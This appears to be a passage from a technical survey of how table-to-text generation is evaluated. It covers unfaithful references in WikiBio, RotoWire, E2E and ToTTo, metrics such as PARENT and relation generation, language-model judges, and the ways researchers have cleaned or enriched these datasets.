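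Newer models seem to keep to their input more closely. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues, 2026) repeated the factual, counterfactual and fictional comparison with nine open-weight models and little-known Czech and Slovak facts. A language model rated how faithful each text was on a scale from 1 to 5, and counterfactual inputs lowered the scores by only 0.05 points. In some cases the models still used facts from memory instead of the input. Given the false date 2013 for the Battle of White Mountain, Llama 4 Scout wrote the true one, 1620.

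Neither experiment scored the texts with PARENT, so the size of the resulting error on WikiBio is unknown. On this evidence, it should be small for a current model given clear instructions. It could be larger for a model fine-tuned on WikiBio, because fine-tuning on the references trains it to add facts from outside the table, some of which it may have memorised correctly. A comparison between two such models could then favour the one that has memorised more of Wikipedia.

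### PARENT-T, which drops the reference

One way to remove the problem is to stop using the reference. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Faithful Neural Table-to-Text Generation with Content-Matching Constraints*, proposed PARENT-T, which keeps only the parts of PARENT that concern the table. Its precision is the average weight of the output's n-grams under the word-overlap model,

Pₙ = Σ c(g) × w(g) / Σ c(g)

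and its recall is TableRecall alone. The final score is the same F-score as before. The table below applies both metrics to the three Dahlquist outputs and to two more, using the same settings as above.

| Output after "was a drummer" | Supported by the infobox | PARENT | PARENT-T |
|---|---|---|---|
| in the California band Grateful Dead. | no | 0.76 | 0.53 |
| (ends here) | yes | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| from Seattle, Washington. | yes | 0.84 | 0.67 |
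| in the Seattle band Silkworm. | no | 0.87 | 0.57 |
| from Skokie, Illinois. | no | 0.83 | 0.67 |

PARENT-T moves the Silkworm output from first place to fourth, but it no longer rewards proper sentences. Words such as "was" and "a" rarely occur in a table, so every ordinary sentence loses precision, and a bare list of the infobox values would get a perfect 1.00. PARENT gives that list 0.80, lower than any of the sentences except the one about the Grateful Dead. PARENT-T is therefore safe only for systems that already write fluently, and it is unsuitable as the only metric for tuning a system.

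Wang and colleagues tested five systems on WikiPerson, a dataset of longer biographies, and had people check 100 outputs from each against the table. PARENT-T ranked the five systems in the same order as the human F-scores for faithfulness. BLEU ranked the same system first but put the other four almost in reverse order. This supports checking the table, but it is little evidence on whether to drop the reference, because ordinary PARENT produced the same order as PARENT-T. Three of the human scores are also within 0.4 points of each other on a 100-point scale.

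*ToTTo* (2020), a dataset in which each table has certain cells highlighted for the system to describe, introduces a different variant. This variant keeps the reference but computes table recall only on the highlighted cells, since a system should not score higher for describing the rest of the table.

### Paraphrases, relations and arithmetic

The last row of the table shows a fault that both metrics share. The infobox lists Skokie as the place where Dahlquist died, and nothing in it suggests he came from there. But the word-overlap model checks only whether words occur somewhere in the table. PARENT scores the output with the false "from Skokie, Illinois" at 0.83, higher than the short, entirely correct output, and PARENT-T cannot distinguish it from the output with the true "from Seattle, Washington".

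Correct paraphrases have the opposite problem. Dhingra and colleagues acknowledge that neither of their models handles paraphrase well and suggest using word vectors where this matters. The same goes for facts that a reader has to work out from several cells. For example, "3 episodes have ratings above 16%", a model output in *FreshTab*, needs a count that no cell gives. Under word overlap, the weight of "3" depends on whether it happens to occur somewhere in the table.

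An entailment check compares meanings instead of words. In *Evaluating Semantic Accuracy of Data-to-Text Generation with Natural Language Inference*, Dušek and Kasner (2020) used a neural network that estimates whether one text entails another, contradicts it or does neither. They turned each fact into a short sentence with a template and ran the check in both directions.

In their example, the facts are that Blue Spice is a pub and that it lies by the riverside, and the output is "You can bring your kids to Blue Spice in the riverside area." The network first estimates the probability that the output entails each fact. This is 0.97 for the riverside fact but only 0.04 for the pub fact, which therefore counts as an omission. The network then estimates the probability that the facts entail the output. This is 0.11, because no fact supports the part about children, so the output counts as containing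 unsupported content.

On a set of restaurant descriptions, this check agreed with a hand-written checking program on 93% of outputs when it only had to separate correct outputs from faulty ones. On WebNLG, it agreed with human ratings over 75% of the time. Dušek and Kasner re-examined 100 of the WebNLG disagreements and found that the check was right in 42 of them. It had more trouble with varied wording. Against expert labels, its accuracy was 98% for one system's outputs but 70% for texts written by people. It also marked "cheap" as an error where the data had a price of less than £20. The omission test suits only tasks in which the output must mention every fact. For WikiBio, where a good sentence uses only some of the infobox, only the test for unsupported content applies.

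Rebuffel and colleagues' Data-QuestEval uses question answering instead. It generates questions from the output and answers them from the table, and also does the reverse. In one of their examples, a garbled output leads to the question "Where did james patson die?", which scores 0 because the answer isn't in the data. A user can see which question failed, whereas a PARENT score of 0.5 doesn't show which part of a sentence is wrong. Data-QuestEval compares answers by meaning, so "French" can match "France".

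Data-QuestEval's correlation with ratings of meaning was 0.735 on WebNLG, compared with 0.640 for PARENT. On WikiBio its correlation was only 0.182, but no other metric tested had a correlation significantly different from zero. A version that checked outputs against the reference instead of the table had lower correlations on both datasets (0.710 and 0.152). Rebuffel and colleagues suspect that inaccurate references caused this.

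Data-QuestEval still depends partly on the references, however. Its question-answering network trains on questions that a program derives from the training references. When a WikiBio reference mentions a band that the infobox lacks, the network learns to answer a question whose answer is not in the table.

Checking arithmetic requires yet another method. *From Tables to Quantified Statements* (2026) has a language model translate each generated statement into a short Python program, which is run on the table. The program tests whether a count or comparison is true, regardless of how it is worded. If the translation is wrong, the program can return a wrong result with no sign of an error.

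### Language models as judges of table descriptions

Specialised checkers may not work well on new kinds of table. *FreshTab* found correlations of only 0.12 and 0.11 between two trained entailment models for tables, TAPAS and TAPEX, and its crowd workers' annotations of errors. A general language model, Llama 3.3 70B, given nearly the same instructions as the crowd workers, reached 0.53. The comparison did not include PARENT, which needs references.

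Judges of this kind have found errors that reference-based scores can miss. *An Empirical Study of Recent Large Language Models* (2026) used two language models to judge six systems on WebNLG. Outputs from the two systems fine-tuned on references failed the faithfulness test in 12% to 23% of cases, compared with 2% to 10% for the four systems that were only prompted. *A Diagnostic Study of Faithfulness in Diffusion Language Models for Table-to-Text Generation* (2026) found a similar split on ToTTo with an entailment check. Fine-tuning gave the best BLEU and ROUGE scores, but one model, LLaDA, was substantially more faithful to the table before fine-tuning.

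The result can still depend on which judge is used. Kochelka and colleagues compared several language models' ratings of 540 texts with their own, using weighted kappa (again 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement). Claude Opus 5 reached 0.78, Kimi K3 0.71 and DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview 0.56. On 108 further texts, DeepSeek fell to 0.35 while the other two barely changed. When the judges rated identical outputs, DeepSeek's ratings also showed a loss of 0.18 points from counterfactual inputs, more than three times the loss in Kimi's ratings. A researcher using only DeepSeek would have concluded that the models' memory interferes with their writing much more than it does.

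## RotoWire game reports with facts missing from the box score

A WikiBio reference is a single sentence, and its unsupported part is often just a name or a phrase. Longer references can contain much more unsupported text. *Challenges in Data-to-Document Generation* (Wiseman, Shieber and Rush, 2017) introduced RotoWire, which pairs the statistics of about 4,900 NBA basketball games with reports by professional journalists. The reports average 337 words. The statistics, known as the box score, come to 628 records per game, such as the number of rebounds (recovered missed shots) by one player.

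Wiseman and colleagues wanted texts written mainly to convey the data, so that it would be fair to check a system's output against the data. RotoWire's journalists seemed suitable because they write for fantasy basketball players, who care mostly about statistics. The best system reached a BLEU score of only 1.78 out of 100 on a larger collection of reports by fans. Wiseman and colleagues blamed the noisy texts, many of which focused on things outside the tables, and set that collection aside.

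RotoWire's journalists also include facts missing from the tables, though less often. One report on a game between the Houston Rockets and the Denver Nuggets gives Dwight Howard's 26 points, 13 rebounds and 30 minutes on court, which are all in the box score. It also includes facts that aren't: he had missed 11 games with a knee injury and come back with a limit of 24 minutes, Houston had won six of its last seven games, and the teams would meet again on Wednesday.

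### Scores based on extracted facts

Wiseman and colleagues found BLEU unsatisfactory for texts of this length because it mainly rewards fluent writing, so they proposed comparing facts instead. Their extractor takes every pair of a name and a number in a sentence and predicts whether the number is a points total, a rebound count, or another statistic for that name, or is unrelated to it. It produces a list of records such as (Dwight Howard, 13, rebounds).

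Nobody has to label training examples for the extractor by hand. A program looks up each pair from the journalists' reports in that game's box score and uses the matching type as the label. Sometimes several types match. In the same game James Harden had 10 rebounds and 10 assists (passes that lead to a score), so the pair (Harden, 10) fits both. The training loss therefore accepts either answer:

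loss = − Σ log Σ p(t | e, m)

The outer sum runs over all pairs of a name e and a number m, and the inner sum runs over all types t for which e has the value m in the box score. If no type matches, the label is "unrelated". The final extractor combines six small neural networks. On new text, it was over 90% accurate and found about 60% of the facts that the box score supports.

Let O be the records extracted from a system's output, R those extracted from the reference, and B the records in the box score. The three scores are:

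- relation generation (RG): the precision |O ∩ B| / |O|, given together with the number of records in O
- content selection (CS): the precision |O ∩ R| / |O| and the recall |O ∩ R| / |R|
- content ordering (CO): 1 minus the number of edits that turn one list of records into the other, divided by the length of the longer list. An edit inserts, deletes or replaces a record, or swaps two neighbours.

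Dhingra and colleagues compared PARENT with RG-F, a score for biographies that adapts the same idea. Relation generation needs no reference, but content selection and ordering compare a system's output with the reference on the facts that the extractor recognizes. Howard's knee injury therefore doesn't affect a system's score. Both metrics still score systems as though one journalist's choice of facts were the right one.

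### A template against neural systems

Wiseman and colleagues tested several neural networks and a simple template. The template states the result, describes the six top scorers in identically structured sentences and ends with each team's next opponent. The table compares the template with the best neural system on the test set. All figures except the number of facts are on a scale from 0 to 100.

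| System | RG precision | Facts per report | CS precision | CS recall | CO | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template | 99.30 | 49.61 | 18.50 | 64.70 | 8.04 | 6.78 |
| Best neural system | 71.82 | 12.82 | 22.17 | 27.16 | 8.68 | 14.49 |

The neural system's BLEU score is more than twice the template's, although more than a quarter of the facts extracted from its reports are wrong. One of its reports said that the Rockets had out-rebounded "the Rockets 49 - 49" and won in front of their home crowd, when they had lost in Salt Lake City.

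The template's low BLEU score is partly justified, because its reports are monotonous and the journalist's reports include fewer than a fifth of the facts they state. The template is also less accurate than its relation generation score of 99.30 suggests. Its last sentence names the Dallas Mavericks and the Bulls as the next opponents after every game, so it is nearly always false. Relation generation doesn't detect this error because the box score doesn't list the next game.

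A later experiment suggests that a low BLEU score means little here. *SportSett:Basketball* (Thomson, Reiter and Sripada, 2020) compared journalists' reports from one season with reports on other games that had the same home team. These reports on the wrong games scored 8.0, while the template scored only 6.78 even though it got nearly every statistic of the right game correct. The test sets differ, so the comparison is rough.

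### Deleting what the box score does not support

Wang (2020), in *Revisiting Challenges in Data-to-Text Generation with Fact Grounding*, estimated that only about 60% of the content of RotoWire's reports can be traced to the box score. Wang sorted the untraceable sentences in 30 reports by hand and found 157, or about five per report:

- 69 (44%) concerned history, such as a player's recent form or career high
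- 33 (21%) concerned the schedule, such as the next game
- 23 (15%) described moments of play, such as a winning shot with one second left
- 23 (15%) were judgements, such as that one player had carried the team
- 9 (6%) combined the statistics of several players

As with WikiBio, reference sentences that state facts missing from the box score train a system to add facts that are not in its input. An invented statement can raise BLEU by sharing words with the reference, and such statements are not counted in the extraction scores.

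Wang repaired the dataset mostly by deleting text, producing RotoWire-FG (for "fact grounding"). A program uses hand-written rules to match the numbers in each report to the box score, for example linking "furnished 12 points" to the points column. Journalists usually finish with one player or team before moving on to the next, so the program treats consecutive sentences about the same one as a unit and keeps the unit if at least one number matches the box score. This rule is lenient, since an unsupported sentence can stay if it shares a unit with a supported one.

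Wang also added figures to the tables that a program can calculate from the existing ones, such as each team's points in the first half, the gap between the teams and the points scored by substitutes. This raised the number of record types from 39 to 61. Wang then added 2,600 games from 2017 to 2019, for a total of about 7,500.

The reports shrank from 334 words to 206 on average, while the number of facts they shared with the box score rose slightly, from 27.2 to 28.5. The larger tables raised the share of numbers the program could trace only slightly, from 72% to 74%, so nearly all of the improvement came from deleting text.

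To test the effect of trimming, Wang trained three existing systems, ED-CC, NCP and ENT, on the original reports and again on the trimmed ones, and scored both versions of each against the untrimmed test reports. ED-CC is the best neural design from 2017, NCP first plans which facts to mention, and ENT tracks the player or team under discussion.

| System | RG precision, original → trimmed | BLEU, original → trimmed | Brevity penalty, original → trimmed |
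|---|---|---|---|
| ED-CC | 74.80 → 79.88 | 14.19 → 8.68 | 1.00 → 0.61 |
| NCP | 87.47 → 91.46 | 16.50 → 10.25 | 0.96 → 0.53 |
| ENT | 91.87 → 93.09 | 16.12 → 10.17 | 0.84 → 0.57 |

After training on the cleaner data, all three systems were more accurate, but each lost more than a third of its BLEU score, so a developer who went by BLEU would have rejected that data. The brevity penalty explains most of the loss, because the systems had learned to write shorter reports while the untrimmed references still contained the injuries and the schedule. Without the penalty, ED-CC's BLEU would have stayed at about 14, NCP's would have risen from about 17 to 19, and ENT's would have fallen from about 19 to 18.

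ENT's gain in precision is less impressive than it looks because its reports became almost formulaic, with repeated statements that one team "were the superior shooters".

When Wang both trained and tested systems on RotoWire-FG, BLEU and relation generation ranked the four neural systems in the same order. The trimmed references no longer included facts the systems could not know, so leaving those facts out no longer lowered a system's BLEU score. But BLEU still measured shared wording rather than accuracy. It ranked the template last, with a score of 12.09, although the template's relation precision was 98.89. The 2017 neural system had a BLEU score of 20.80 and a relation precision of only 82.16.

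### Marking errors by hand

Wang's best system reached a relation precision of 95.70, but when Wang read its reports on 30 games, about 9% of the sentences contained a wrong claim and 3% had no support in the tables.

*A Gold Standard Methodology for Evaluating Accuracy in Data-To-Text Systems* (Thomson and Reiter, 2020) presents a more careful check. Three people who know basketball read each report, look up the game on a statistics website, mark every error and assign it to one of six types. A researcher then combines the marks and keeps the errors that at least two readers found. If a sentence can be corrected in several ways, the readers choose the one with the fewest corrections. For example, if a sentence gives Lou Williams the points and rebounds of Solomon Hill, they mark one wrong name rather than two wrong numbers.

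Thomson and Reiter judge a report by whether it is true in the real world, arguing that this is what readers care about. A system that correctly guesses the next opponent has made no error under their rule. The crowd workers who rated WikiBio, by contrast, had instructions to penalize anything missing from the table. Thomson and Reiter's rule also allows sensible inferences, such as that the Memphis Grizzlies played a home game in Memphis, unless the game was elsewhere.

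In the first trial, 21 reports by three neural systems contained 418 errors, about 20 per report. Thomson and Reiter put the limit for publication at less than one error per report. The three readers agreed well on the type of error, with a kappa of 0.79, but the method costs about $30 per report.

In *Evaluating factual accuracy in complex data-to-text*, Thomson, Reiter and Sundararajan (2023) extended the count to 90 system reports, 30 from each of the same three systems, and applied the method to 40 of RotoWire's own references. The table gives the average number of marks per report, with the system figures averaged over the three systems.

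| Error type | Example | Systems | Journalists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | a first-half score of 59–42 that was really 46–52 | 7.50 | 0.93 |
| Name | "Monday" for a game on Wednesday | 5.90 | 0.25 |
| Word | "out-scored" for the team that was behind | 5.10 | 0.28 |
| Context | a player mentioned as if he belonged to the other team | 0.54 | 0.10 |
| Not checkable | a player's average for the season so far | 0.93 | 3.25 |
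| Other | a nonsensical phrase | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Total | | 19.99 | 4.83 |

Excluding uncheckable statements, a reference contains 1.58 errors on average. Some are disputable, such as calling a team "desperate" when it had won half its games. Others are slips, such as listing 43 minutes for a player who played 34. The readers were probably paying attention, because they found 94% of the 355 errors the researchers planted in the reports.

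Relation generation misses many of the errors that the method finds. In their 2020 trial, Thomson and Reiter found that it detected only 34% of the wrong numbers and 39% of the wrong names, and it cannot detect the other types. The extractor is trained only on facts in the data, so its training includes no invented ones. It also does poorly on facts that the box score gives in a different form, such as a half-time score when the table has only the four quarters. Two of the three systems in the 2023 count had relation precisions above 87% in earlier tests but averaged 17 and 19 errors per report.

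Thomson and Reiter (2021), in *Generation Challenges*, traced some of the systems' errors to the references. In 60 system reports, 290 of the 317 wrong names were teams or days of the week, and name errors rose sharply in the last sentence, where journalists usually announce the next games. The systems had learned to end the same way, but their input contained no schedule, so the games they announced were usually wrong.

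The same paper reports a competition to find cheaper checks. The best automatic checker found 69% of the errors, and 76% of the errors it flagged were real. It used fixed rules to write true sentences about the game, then used a language model to compare each sentence of the report with the most similar of these. The only checker that also consulted the journalists' reports found 52% of the errors, and about half of those it flagged were not real. None of the automatic checkers found any context errors.

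### Adding the missing data to the input

Unlike RotoWire-FG, SportSett:Basketball keeps the journalists' reports whole. Thomson, Reiter and Sripada paired them with a larger database, which covers the regular seasons from 2014 to 2018 and adds each game's stadium and location, the previous and following games, and the individual plays.

SportSett also corrects the division into training and test data. Iso, Uehara and colleagues noticed in *Learning to Select, Track, and Generate for Data-to-Text* (2019) that some games have two reports, one in the training data and the other in the test or tuning data. SportSett divides the data by season instead, with 2014 to 2016 for training, 2017 for tuning and 2018 for testing. A report often draws on the team's earlier games that season, and this division keeps those games in the same part of the data as the report.

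*Studying the Impact of Filling Information Gaps on the Output Quality* (Thomson, Zhao and Sripada, 2020) tests whether adding the missing data helps. The researchers gave one of the neural systems from the error counts the date, stadium and attendance of the game, along with the date, place and teams of each side's next game. They trained it ten times with the additions and ten times without. With the additions, relation precision rose from about 70% to about 76%, and content selection also improved. BLEU rose by 0.03 to 0.25 points on its 100-point scale, which is not statistically significant. The extractor in this test could also recognize days of the week and next opponents, so it counted some of the errors that the original one ignored.

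These additions cover the missing facts that are easiest to supply. In Wang's sample, the schedule accounted for about a fifth of the untraceable sentences and history for more than two fifths. History is much harder to supply. A journalist may write that a player had at least 20 points and 10 rebounds in three of his last five games, and there are far too many possible statements of this kind to calculate in advance. Either the system gets the raw data and does the arithmetic itself, or someone has to decide which totals it will need. Injuries and plans to limit a player's minutes can't be worked out from statistics.

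Whether it is better to delete unsupported text from the reports or add the missing facts to the data depends on the purpose of the dataset. RotoWire-FG is more practical for comparing how faithfully systems describe a table, because it takes little work to make and a system that has only the box score can in principle write everything in a trimmed reference. But deleting text changes the task. Thomson, Zhao and Sripada object that Wang's approach removes some of the most common kinds of sentence, such as the one about the next opponents, although the aim is to do what the journalist does.

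The 3.25 uncheckable statements per reference are mostly this kind of content. Journalists use first-hand information and their knowledge of the teams' history to explain why a result matters. The 2023 study concludes that a system could stop inventing facts entirely and still fall short of the journalists, because it would lack these insights. This is evidence of what journalists consider worth writing, but it doesn't measure what readers want, and fantasy players may well be content with the numbers. For reports that people will read, though, a richer input is the better fix, because it removes the reason for guessing and keeps what readers could not get from the table.

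Neither repair makes the reference a complete guide to what a good report should say, because two journalists covering the same game choose different facts. Wang suggests collecting several references per game, which is feasible in sport, where several outlets cover each game.

### Language models on game reports

Current language models can write these reports without training on RotoWire, so they do not pick up its habits in the same way. *Tree-of-Text* (Chiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven ways of prompting GPT-4o mini, a small 2024 model, on RotoWire-FG. The paper's own method has the model split the tables into smaller ones by selecting, sorting or filtering rows and columns, write a short text about each, and merge the texts into a report.

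All seven methods had a relation precision between 93.5% and 95.1%, about the same as Wang's best trained system. Three annotators checked reports on ten games against the tables, and their counts of supported and contradicted facts differed much more between methods.

| Report | RG precision | Supported facts | Contradicted facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journalist's reference | – | 9.00 | 0.44 |
| Chain-of-Thought (the model reasons step by step first) | 93.54 | 10.22 | 2.11 |
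| Chain-of-Table (the model edits the table step by step first) | 94.95 | 11.11 | 0.56 |
| Tree-of-Text | 95.11 | 13.33 | 0.44 |

Tree-of-Text contradicted the tables no more often than the journalists did and reported about 50% more facts. Chain-of-Thought contradicted the tables almost five times as often, although its relation precision was only 1.6 points lower. The sample is small, but this result agrees with Thomson and Reiter's finding that the relation generation metric fails to detect most errors. The annotators rated the journalists' reports the most concise and Tree-of-Text's among the least concise.

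*Input Matters* (2025) gives the model a game's complete play-by-play record, which contains far more than a box score. The record is supplied in three formats ranging from 13,000 to about 80,000 tokens. The paper evaluates the resulting 450- to 500-word summaries with an adapted version of the manual error-marking method.

Facts missing from the box score also cause problems when researchers reverse the task and generate tables from the reports. *Map&Make* (2025), which does this with RotoWire, instructs the model to keep only statistics from the game in question. Its test tables also needed correction because some entries had no support in the reports.

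Chiang and colleagues say their method is limited by its lack of outside information, such as player rankings and earlier results, and suggest letting the model fetch it from the web. That would supply much of the history that SportSett's additions could not, but it would be almost impossible to list what a system's input contained, and so to check an output against it. Thomson, Reiter and Sundararajan give this difficulty as one reason for judging reports by whether they are true.

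## E2E and ToTTo, where the input or the reference was corrected

WikiBio and RotoWire pair tables with texts that people wrote for other purposes. For *The E2E Dataset* (Novikova, Dušek and Rieser, 2017), people instead wrote restaurant descriptions directly from the data, but many of the descriptions still don't match it.

Each E2E item starts from a list of three to eight attributes, such as the restaurant's name, food, price range, customer rating and area. Crowd workers turned 6,039 of these lists into 51,426 short descriptions, so most lists have several references. The workers had to include all the useful information but could skip any attribute they considered unimportant. For a fifth of the data, they saw a picture with icons on a city map instead of a list. *Findings of the E2E NLG Challenge* (2018), the report on a competition that used the data, explains that the pictures make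 the sentences more varied, because workers can't copy a list's wording, but also introduce noise.

In a random sample of 50 E2E pairs, Novikova and colleagues found omitted attributes in 22% and added information in 18%. Two earlier, smaller restaurant datasets had no omissions, and additions in 6% and 0% of pairs. Many of E2E's mismatches were trivial. Workers often left out the word "restaurant", or used it when the list gave no type of place. A reader would hardly notice, but a neural network trained on the pairs learns to omit attributes sometimes.

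### Rewriting the list to fit the text

Dušek, Howcroft and Rieser (2019), in *Semantic Noise Matters for Neural Natural Language Generation*, changed the lists and left the descriptions alone, because a program could correct the lists but not rewrite the prose. Their script searches each description for word patterns that signal attribute values and writes a new list from the matches. They tuned the patterns on 500 pairs.

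One of the lists describes a coffee shop called Cotto. A worker wrote "Cotto is a coffee shop that serves English food in the city centre" and a second sentence giving the landmark and the low rating. The table shows the list before and after correction.

| Attribute | Original list | Corrected list |
|---|---|---|
| name | Cotto | Cotto |
| type of place | coffee shop | coffee shop |
| food | English | English |
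| price range | less than £20 | (removed) |
| customer rating | low | low |
| area | riverside | city centre |
| near | The Portland Arms | The Portland Arms |

With the original list, this reference omits the price and gives the wrong area. With the corrected list, it has no faults.

The differences between the old and new lists also give an error rate for the original data:

error rate = (added + missing + wrong attributes) / number of attributes in the list

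By the script's count, this was 17.7% for the training data and 11.5% for the test data. It is zero by definition for the cleaned data.

Dušek and colleagues also removed training pairs that overlapped with the test set, which cut the training descriptions from 42,061 to 33,525. The test set still has 4,693 descriptions, but because descriptions that used to share a list now often have different ones, the number of distinct lists rose from 630 to 1,358. The average list now has 3.5 references instead of 7.4.

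### What the corrected lists changed

Dušek and colleagues trained two systems on the original pairs and again on the cleaned pairs, and tested every version on both test sets. The stronger system, TGen, is a recurrent network that served as the baseline in the E2E competition. It writes several candidate sentences for each list, and a reranker picks the one that seems to match the list best. The table gives TGen's errors as percentages of the attributes, averaged over five training runs, with and without the reranker.

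| Test lists | Reranker | Training lists | Added | Missing | Wrong | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| original | no | original | 0.06 | 15.77 | 0.11 | 63.37 |
| original | no | cleaned | 0.20 | 0.56 | 0.21 | 65.87 |
| original | yes | original | 0.14 | 4.11 | 0.03 | 66.41 |
| original | yes | cleaned | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 66.24 |
| cleaned | no | original | 0.34 | 9.81 | 0.15 | 36.85 |
| cleaned | no | cleaned | 0.17 | 1.31 | 0.25 | 40.19 |
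| cleaned | yes | original | 0.40 | 3.59 | 0.07 | 39.23 |
| cleaned | yes | cleaned | 0.07 | 0.72 | 0.08 | 40.73 |

Nearly all the errors are omissions, and cleaning the training lists removed most of them. On the original test lists, cleaning alone cut the total error rate from 15.94% to 0.97%, compared with 4.27% for the reranker alone.

For TGen with its reranker, cleaning the training data cut missing attributes from 4.11% to 0.02%, but BLEU on the original test set fell slightly, from 66.41 to 66.24. Many of the original references leave out attributes, so an output that does the same can still match them well. On the cleaned test set, BLEU is 1.5 points higher for the version with cleaner training data. BLEU scores are lower on that set, but this doesn't mean that the outputs are worse, since each attribute list has about half as many references.

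Dušek and colleagues also corrected one kind of mismatch at a time in the training lists to find out which did the harm. Removing the attributes that the text omits cut the error rate of TGen with its reranker on the original test lists from 4.27% to 0.53%, while inserting the attributes that the text adds cut it only to 3.09%. Additions are easier to see on the cleaned test set, where their rate was 0.40% with the original training data. Inserting the added attributes into the training lists lowered that rate to 0.05%, while removing the omitted ones lowered it only to 0.37%. Each kind of mismatch in the training pairs therefore mostly led the system to make the same kind of error, though additions were rare to begin with.

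Part of the gain may come from the cleaned lists being more varied than the original ones, since more varied training data can improve a system even if the data is no more accurate. Dušek and colleagues think accuracy is the main cause, because the gain also appears on the cleaned test set, where the items are equally varied. They left properly separating the two effects to later work.

The same script cleaned the data and counted the errors, so its mistakes could have affected the results. Dušek and colleagues therefore read 100 outputs from each of four versions of TGen. The version trained on the original data left out 22 attributes and produced 14 slightly awkward sentences, while the version trained on the fully cleaned data left out none and produced 5. The script had misjudged only 2 of the 400 outputs.

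Clean pairs didn't rescue the second system, SC-LSTM. Its error rate on the original test lists was 31.5% before cleaning and 29.4% after.

### Wordings the patterns miss

The script is less reliable on descriptions written by people, who vary their wording more than a network does. When Dušek and colleagues checked 200 cleaned pairs by hand, they found errors in 4.2% of the attributes, spread over 39 pairs. Another description of Cotto mentions "a price range of £20". The script's patterns did not recognise this as a price range, so the script removed the price from the list, although it is still in the text.

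In *E2E Refined Dataset*, Toyama, Sudoh and Nakamura (2022) corrected all the lists in the dataset by hand and counted the errors in earlier versions. The table shows the sums of their counts.

| Error | Original, all parts | Cleaned, all parts | Original, test part | Cleaned, test part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the list, not in the text | 13,342 | 25 | 1,315 | 1 |
| In the text, not in the list | 10,307 | 5,691 | 16 | 745 |
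| Different values | 11,029 | 7,077 | 945 | 666 |

The script removed almost all the omissions, which had done the most damage in training, and reduced the other two kinds of error by between a third and a half. In the test part, however, unsupported attributes rose from 16 to 745, or about one for every six references. Many of the original test lists contained all eight attributes, so a description could hardly add an unsupported one. The script probably created most of the 745 by removing attributes whose wording it didn't recognise. The cleaned E2E test set therefore still contains some divergent references.

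Toyama and colleagues had to change some of the texts as well. A system can't work out the price "£23" from a list that gives only the range "£20-25", so they replaced such prices in the descriptions with the range from the list. They also corrected more than 3,700 typing errors. They warn that their corrections may not be exhaustive.

Some additions fit no attribute. *Impact of enriched meaning representations for language generation in dialogue tasks* (2026) prints an E2E pair for the Cambridge Blue, a cheap pub with English food near Café Brazil. The description adds Tuscan beef and a price of £10.50. E2E has no attribute for a single dish, so correcting the list cannot make this reference faithful, and someone would have to cut the sentence instead.

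### How ToTTo's annotators revised Wikipedia sentences

*ToTTo* cuts unsupported content from the reference sentences. Its developers at Google wanted to avoid the errors of WikiBio but keep the variety of real prose, which people often fail to produce when they write from a list.

A program first collected pairs of Wikipedia tables and sentences that were likely to be related. It used three rules, each of which supplied about a third of the pairs:

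- The sentence and a table on the same page share a number with at least three non-zero digits that isn't a date.
- The sentence contains the contents of at least three cells from one row of a table on its page.
- The sentence links to a list page, whose table links back to the sentence's page.

Annotators then discarded the few unreadable tables and highlighted the cells that support the sentence, either directly or by inference. They dropped about 30% of the pairs because the table supported no part of the sentence. In the remaining sentences, they deleted every phrase the table did not support and replaced pronouns and other unclear subjects with names. A second group of annotators corrected the grammar.

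One sentence comes from the article on the German sprinter Gabriele Becker, whose table lists her international competitions. In the original sentence, Becker wins the German under-23 title over 100 metres and is then selected for an individual event and the relay at the 1995 World Championships. The annotator highlighted the cells for the year, the competition and the two events. The next table shows the later revisions of the sentence, and its last two columns cover the whole dataset.

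| Step | The Becker sentence | Sentences changed | Average length afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | as described above | – | 26.6 |
| Deletion | "she at the 1995 World Championships in both individually and in the relay" | 85.3% | 15.9 |
| New subject | now begins "Gabriele Becker competed" | 68.3% | 17.2 |
| Grammar | "Gabriele Becker competed at the 1995 World Championships both individually and in the relay." | 27.0% | 17.4 |

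The German title is gone because the table covers only international competitions. So is the selection, since the table shows only that she ran.

The finished dataset has 120,761 training examples and 7,700 each for tuning and testing, drawn from 83,141 different tables. The median table has 87 cells, of which annotators highlighted 3. A system receives the table with those cells highlighted and has to describe them in one sentence. ToTTo therefore adjusts the input too. Much like E2E's corrected lists, the highlighting shows the system which facts the reference contains.

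Three annotators worked on each item in the tuning and test sets. All three chose exactly the same cells in 73.7% of cases, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.86. Their sentences diverged more with each step. BLEU between two annotators' versions of the same sentence was 82.2 after deletion, 72.6 after the change of subject and 69.0 at the end. The final score is still far above the BLEU of 43.2 between the original and final sentences, so the annotators mostly made the same changes.

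### Ratings of the references and the systems

ToTTo's developers trained several systems and had people rate 500 outputs from each of the best two. Both are versions of BERT-to-BERT, which builds on the language model BERT, and they differ only in BERT's pretraining text. The raters also judged the references, by treating one of them as if it were a system's output. All figures are percentages except BLEU. A test table counts as seen if a training table has the same set of headers, and as unseen otherwise.

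| Text | Fluent | Faithful | Highlighted cells covered | Faithful, seen / unseen | BLEU, seen / unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 99.3 | 93.6 | 94.8 | 96.5 / 91.4 | – |
| BERT trained on books | 88.1 | 76.2 | 89.0 | 78.7 / 74.2 | 52.7 / 34.8 |
| BERT trained on books and Wikipedia | 87.3 | 73.6 | 87.3 | 81.1 / 66.6 | 52.7 / 35.1 |

By this measure, 93.6% of ToTTo's references are faithful, compared with 38% of WikiBio's in Dhingra and colleagues' test. The ToTTo figure is probably a little high, because raters accepted a statement if either the table or another reference supported it. All the references for an item derive from the same Wikipedia sentence, so an unsupported phrase that two annotators failed to delete would pass.

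BLEU falls by about 18 points from seen to unseen tables, and PARENT by about 12. Faithfulness falls by 4.5 points for the version trained on books and by 14.5 for the other. The references also score five points lower on unseen tables, so those tables may be harder to describe.

The version trained on Wikipedia might have had an unfair advantage, because its training data included the test references as they were before revision. Its overall BLEU was 44.0, against 43.9 for the version trained on books, so any advantage was negligible for these models.

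### Faithful references and unfaithful systems

About a quarter of the outputs contained something that neither the table nor a reference supported, although the training references were mostly faithful. One system wrote that Western Province had won a 1939 rugby match 17–6 when the team had lost it by that score. ToTTo's developers conclude that clean references alone don't make a neural system faithful. Cleaning removed nearly all the errors on E2E, but that is a much easier case, with eight attributes and a few values for most of them.

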